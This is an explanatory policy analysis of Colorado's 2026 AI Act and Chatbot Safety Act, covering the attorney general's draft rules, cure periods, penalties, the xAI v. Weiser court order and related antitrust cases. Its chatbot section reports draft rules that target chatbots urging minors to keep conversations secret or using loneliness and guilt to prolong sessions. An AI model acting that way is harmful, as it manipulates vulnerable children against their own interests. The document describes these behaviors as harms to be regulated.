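In August the Colorado Department of Law asked whether the hospital should remain responsible for every deployer duty in such cases, and whether vendors should have to help with requests for data and corrections. One possible model was the Colorado Privacy Act's treatment of processors, which are companies that handle data for other companies.

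The August draft rules addressed only a related problem. They would require a "midstream developer", which builds another company's covered program into its own product, to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documentation and pass it on to its customers. Otherwise the hospital might receive instructions for the finished product but no information about the limits of the model inside it.

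The interim draft's presumption about data sources puts more responsibility on the hospital. This gives the hospital a reason to demand the information in its contract with the vendor, but a small employer may have little power to insist. The presumption also differs from Weiser's stated preference for placing duties on developers first.

The office also asked whether developers should have to disclose any tests they performed, or admit that they performed none. This requirement could shift some of the burden back to developers. It would not force anyone to test a program, but a hospital would know when it was buying an untested one.

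### The Chatbot Safety Act

The office used the same proceeding to write rules for the Chatbot Safety Act (House Bill 26-1263), which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. That law requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is AI, and have procedures for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. Operators must also protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence and may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional such as a therapist.

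The law requires operators to send the attorney general's office an annual report, including any extra measures of their safeguards that the attorney general considers necessary, but it gives few details. Although the law does not require the attorney general to write rules, he decided that they would make the duties clearer. The decision fits the concern about chatbots and children that Weiser expressed in his November 2025 letter to Congress.

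The August draft describes chatbot behavior that operators should test for when the user is a minor, such as encouraging a child to keep conversations secret or using loneliness or guilt to prolong them. By default, a chatbot could not retain information from a minor's earlier sessions, and the operator could not train the service on the minor's data. Operators would also have to try to prevent people from creating chatbot profiles with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" if the name would mislead a reasonable user.

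Operators' annual reports would have to include the total number of conversations and the share of referrals to crisis services that involved a real risk, along with the number of referrals. The extra figures would help readers interpret a high number of referrals, which could mean that a service detects danger well, has many users or raises many false alarms. The draft also appears to contain a mistake, since the first report is due on July 1, 2027, but must cover all of 2027.

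FPF had asked for a clearer exemption for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". The August draft exempts chatbots limited to bounded tasks, such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment, if they cannot produce sexually explicit material or discuss suicide or self-harm. FPF also wanted flexible rules on age estimation. The draft accepts several methods, and whether a method is commercially reasonable depends partly on the operator's size and costs. Operators could not make government identification the only option or rely solely on users to state their own age.

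## How the attorney general can enforce the law, and what holds enforcement back

The 2026 Act lets the attorney general sue companies that break it, but a federal court order will probably protect them from enforcement over anything they do in the first weeks or months of 2027. Even after that, most first-time violators will get a chance to fix the problem before a lawsuit.

### From complaint to penalty

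Suppose the Denver hospital uses its scoring program to reject 200 applicants and never explains to them the program's part in the decisions, though the Act requires it to. One applicant complains to the attorney general's office. Under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the office can demand documents and question people under oath. The hospital's records should show which applicants it rejected and what it told them.

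The final text of the Act requires the attorney general to send the hospital a notice of violation before suing, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The hospital then has 60 days from receiving the notice to fix the violation. If it fails, the attorney general can sue it for a deceptive trade practice.

The Act's enforcement section does not specify what a cure involves. The hospital could send the 200 missing explanations, but that would not help an applicant who might have corrected a false record before the hospital hired someone else. The attorney general could decide that such a violation cannot be cured and sue immediately.

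The attorney general can also skip the cure period after showing that a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The meaning of "repeatedly" is unclear when software produces the violations, since one faulty letter template could cause 200 of them in an afternoon. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the office to limit both exceptions to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance". That wording would not settle the hospital's case, because the template is a single mistake that affects everyone.

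The cure requirement expires on January 1, 2030. After that, the attorney general may still warn companies before suing but does not have to. The office's duty to report to lawmakers every January on its lawsuits and cure periods expires on the same day. The first report is due in January 2028, so lawmakers will get only two.

ArentFox Schiff put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The Consumer Protection Act counts each consumer or transaction involved as a separate violation, so the hospital's 200 missing explanations could cost it up to $4 million. A court can impose much less. If the violation came to light during a lawsuit, the court may also consider that the hospital fixed it within 60 days of written notice. Penalties go to the state, not to the applicants.

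Lawmakers gave the office only $46,190 in new money for this work in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. The office already has consumer protection lawyers, but the Act covers organizations of every size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan noted. Weiser's warning that he could not police so many deployers still applies, although deployers now have fewer duties.

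Some important decisions are also outside the attorney general's reach. The Act exempts health care providers that are subject to federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. A hospital has to explain a rejected job application but generally not a decision about treatment. It must still tell patients that it uses technology the Act covers, and give them more detail if a program decides whether they qualify for financial assistance. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado statute on algorithms count as complying with the Act in their insurance business.

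### What individuals can still do

A rejected applicant cannot sue the hospital for breaking the 2026 Act. Injured consumers and district attorneys can ordinarily bring their own cases under the Consumer Protection Act, but lawmakers decided that only the attorney general can enforce this law. Companies therefore avoid class actions over a badly worded notice. But if the attorney general's office ignores a complaint, the applicant has no other way to enforce the right to an explanation.

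Other laws still allow private suits. An applicant who suspects that the program screens out older people can sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and the hospital cannot defend itself by showing that it complied with the 2026 Act. If both the hospital and the developer contributed to the discrimination, the court divides the fault between them.

The developer is liable only if the hospital used the program in a way the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. If the hospital used a shift-scheduling program to choose whom to fire, the developer would normally escape liability. The Act also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer cannot use its bargaining power to shift its own share of the liability onto a small customer.

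These provisions partly address the complaint that developers and deployers would blame each other. But the Act does not let an applicant collect the whole sum from either company unless existing law allows it. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant may lose the developer's share.

Discrimination is also hard for an outsider to prove. An applicant's first evidence that something went wrong may be the explanation and personal data they are entitled to under the Act, so weak enforcement of the disclosure duties would make private suits harder too.

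### xAI's lawsuit and the court order

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the 2024 Act was due to take effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six claims, based on the Constitution's protections for free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. Its central argument was that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force developers to promote Colorado's opinions on subjects such as racial justice. In a passage quoted in Mealey’s' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), xAI accused the state of trying to embed its "preferred views" in AI systems.

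On April 24 the court let the Justice Department join the case on xAI's side. The same day, Weiser, xAI and the department asked the court to suspend the case. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes their motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 Act, or any law that replaced it, until rulemaking had ended.

Weiser gave up little by agreeing to hold off on enforcing the 2024 Act. Lawmakers were trying to rewrite it, and Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later, so a court fight over the old text would have been mostly wasted. But Weiser also agreed to hold off on enforcing the replacement, whose contents lawmakers had not yet settled.

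The order that followed on April 27 lasts longer than the period in Weiser's statement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general may not investigate or otherwise act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days afterward. The ban applies to the 2024 Act and to any law passed in the same legislative session to replace or amend it, and therefore to the 2026 Act.

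The protection depends on when a violation happens, so the attorney general cannot wait for the ruling and then penalize earlier conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the order.

The order also appears to protect every company. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described Weiser's promise as one not to enforce the Act against xAI, but the order contains no such limit. The Denver hospital would benefit as much as xAI does. The temporary arrangement is broader than the injunction xAI requested in its complaint, which would have protected only xAI.

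It is less clear whether the order covers the Chatbot Safety Act. The order's wording might include the act, which the Colorado Attorney General describes as an amendment to the same part of the statutes, but xAI sued before lawmakers passed the act.

None of this suspends the 2026 Act. The hospital's duties begin on January 1, and the order does not stop a rejected applicant from suing for discrimination. Private plaintiffs could therefore test some of the Act's liability provisions in court before the attorney general can open an investigation.

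### When enforcement could begin

A violation on January 1 would fall outside the order only if the court ruled on xAI's motion by December 17, which is close to impossible. The attorney general's office still has to adopt final rules, and xAI can wait until after it does to file the motion. The docket up to November 16 shows only one development since April, a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

If the office adopts the rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12, the day Weiser becomes governor, to file its motion. The order sets no deadline for the court's ruling, but two of xAI's other lawsuits give a rough idea of the timing. In Minnesota, where xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, a judge ruled 37 days after the company's motion, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In California, Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025) shows 66 days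 between the day xAI sued and the report that a judge had refused to block the law it challenged.

| Step, if the office adopts rules on December 15 | Ruling after 37 days | Ruling after 66 days |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for xAI's motion | January 12 | January 12 |
| Court rules | February 18 | March 19 |
| Last day on which violations are protected | March 4 | April 2 |
| Earliest lawsuit if the company gets 60 days to cure | Early May | Early June |

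xAI could shorten this schedule by filing early. The court could easily lengthen it, because the Minnesota judge was dealing with a law about to take effect, while in Colorado the order already protects everyone and there is less reason to hurry. If the office adopts its rules later than December 15, the deadline for xAI's motion moves back by the same number of days. The order also does not say what happens if xAI never files. Without a motion there would be no ruling to start the final 14 days, and the attorney general would presumably have to ask the court to lift the ban.

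xAI will probably need to rewrite its complaint to attack the 2026 Act's disclosure duties, and the California case suggests that these may be harder to block. The law there requires developers to disclose what data they used to train their models, and the judge found that xAI had not shown that it would expose trade secrets. The Minnesota ruling is less useful as a guide. The judge refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, whereas in Colorado the court itself set the timetable.

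Companies could also argue that the attorney general's office adopted its most important optional rule, on "materially influence", before it had the power to do so. Most of the 2026 Act takes effect on January 1, but lawmakers made a few provisions effective immediately so that rulemaking could start. Those provisions include the two sections that require rules and section 6-1-1706(6), which is about adding parties to lawsuits, but not section 6-1-1706(5), which permits rules on "materially influence". The omission looks like a numbering mistake, but companies could still rely on it. The office could respond by citing its general power to make rules under the Consumer Protection Act.

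### A promise of leniency

Business groups want more time than the court order gives them. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the rules would take effect on the same day as the statute, leaving companies no time to prepare after seeing the final text. Industry groups asked again for more time at the October hearing, Law360 reported.

The office replied in a letter accompanying the interim draft that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use its discretion while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind the office, does not define "egregious" or "intentional", and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. He asked for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules are published, a grace period or a staged start. If the office lacks the power to delay, he wanted it to say so and to write its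 enforcement policy into the rules.

He is right that the promise binds nobody, and Weiser will be in office for only the first 11 days of 2027. But until 2030, the Act itself also protects companies acting in good faith by requiring a chance to cure most first violations that are not deliberate. A 12-month delay would mainly help companies that need time to build new systems, while people would go another year without explanations or reviews. Staged dates would be a better compromise, since a company can post a notice much sooner than it can train people to review decisions.

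The promise may also be too lenient. Someone who loses an apartment because of a false record suffers the same harm whether the landlord acted intentionally or carelessly. If the office pursued only intentional violations, careless companies would have little reason to improve until they received a notice.

### Cases under older laws

The court order does not prevent the office from using other laws against companies that use AI, and under Weiser it has done so. In August 2024 Colorado, seven other states and the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used it to recommend prices to all of them. The landlords could then raise rents together without meeting. Antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate prices whatever tool they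 use, so the states did not need an AI law.

The case produced settlements within about 15 months. In November 2025 Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, including Colorado, and to stop using rent software that relies on competitors' private data. RealPage settled with the Justice Department the same month and accepted limits on the data its software can use. The case supports Weiser's view that existing laws can deal with some harms from algorithms. But antitrust law is a poor substitute for the 2026 Act, because it does not help a tenant whom a program rejects over someone else's criminal record. The case also required several governments to work together, which is not practical for every faulty hiring program.

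The Google case concerns which companies get to sell AI. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. A year later the judge banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. But he still allowed Google to pay for default placement, and few newcomers can outbid it for a place on the iPhone. Because of those payments, Weiser attacked the remedy as a barrier to generative AI companies.

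His objection is persuasive for small companies but less so for the market as a whole. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without being anyone's default search engine, and the ban on exclusive contracts lets Apple offer rival AI products alongside Google's. The judge later limited default contracts to one year, which gives competitors regular chances to bid. But money still matters in those bids, and Google has far more than most of its challengers.

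### The next attorney general

Jena Griswold, Colorado's Democratic secretary of state, will succeed Weiser on January 12. She defeated the Republican Michael Allen in November, according to KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026). As secretary of state she supported a 2024 law requiring disclosure of AI-generated deepfakes of political candidates, but she has no known public position on how to enforce the 2026 Act. The Denver Focal's *Griswold Taps Polis Legal Counsel, Appellate Partner for Top AG Posts* (2026) reported that her chief deputy will be Kara Veitch, formerly Governor Polis's top lawyer. Veitch's work for Polis is weak evidence of how either of them will enforce the Act.

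Griswold will inherit all the office's powers under the Act. She will decide whom to investigate, which violations companies can cure and whether to keep Weiser's promise of leniency. After taking comments and holding a hearing, she can also change his rules, including the standard for "materially influences." The xAI order will bind her because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity. Her lawyers will probably have to answer the company's motion.

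As governor, Weiser will have no authority to tell Griswold which companies to sue, because voters elect the attorney general separately. He will be able to sign or veto changes to the Act, including any bill to extend the cure period before it expires in 2030. He will also propose the state budget, which affects how many people the attorney general's office can assign to AI cases, and appoint the insurance commissioner, who can write rules on what insurers must disclose to consumers.
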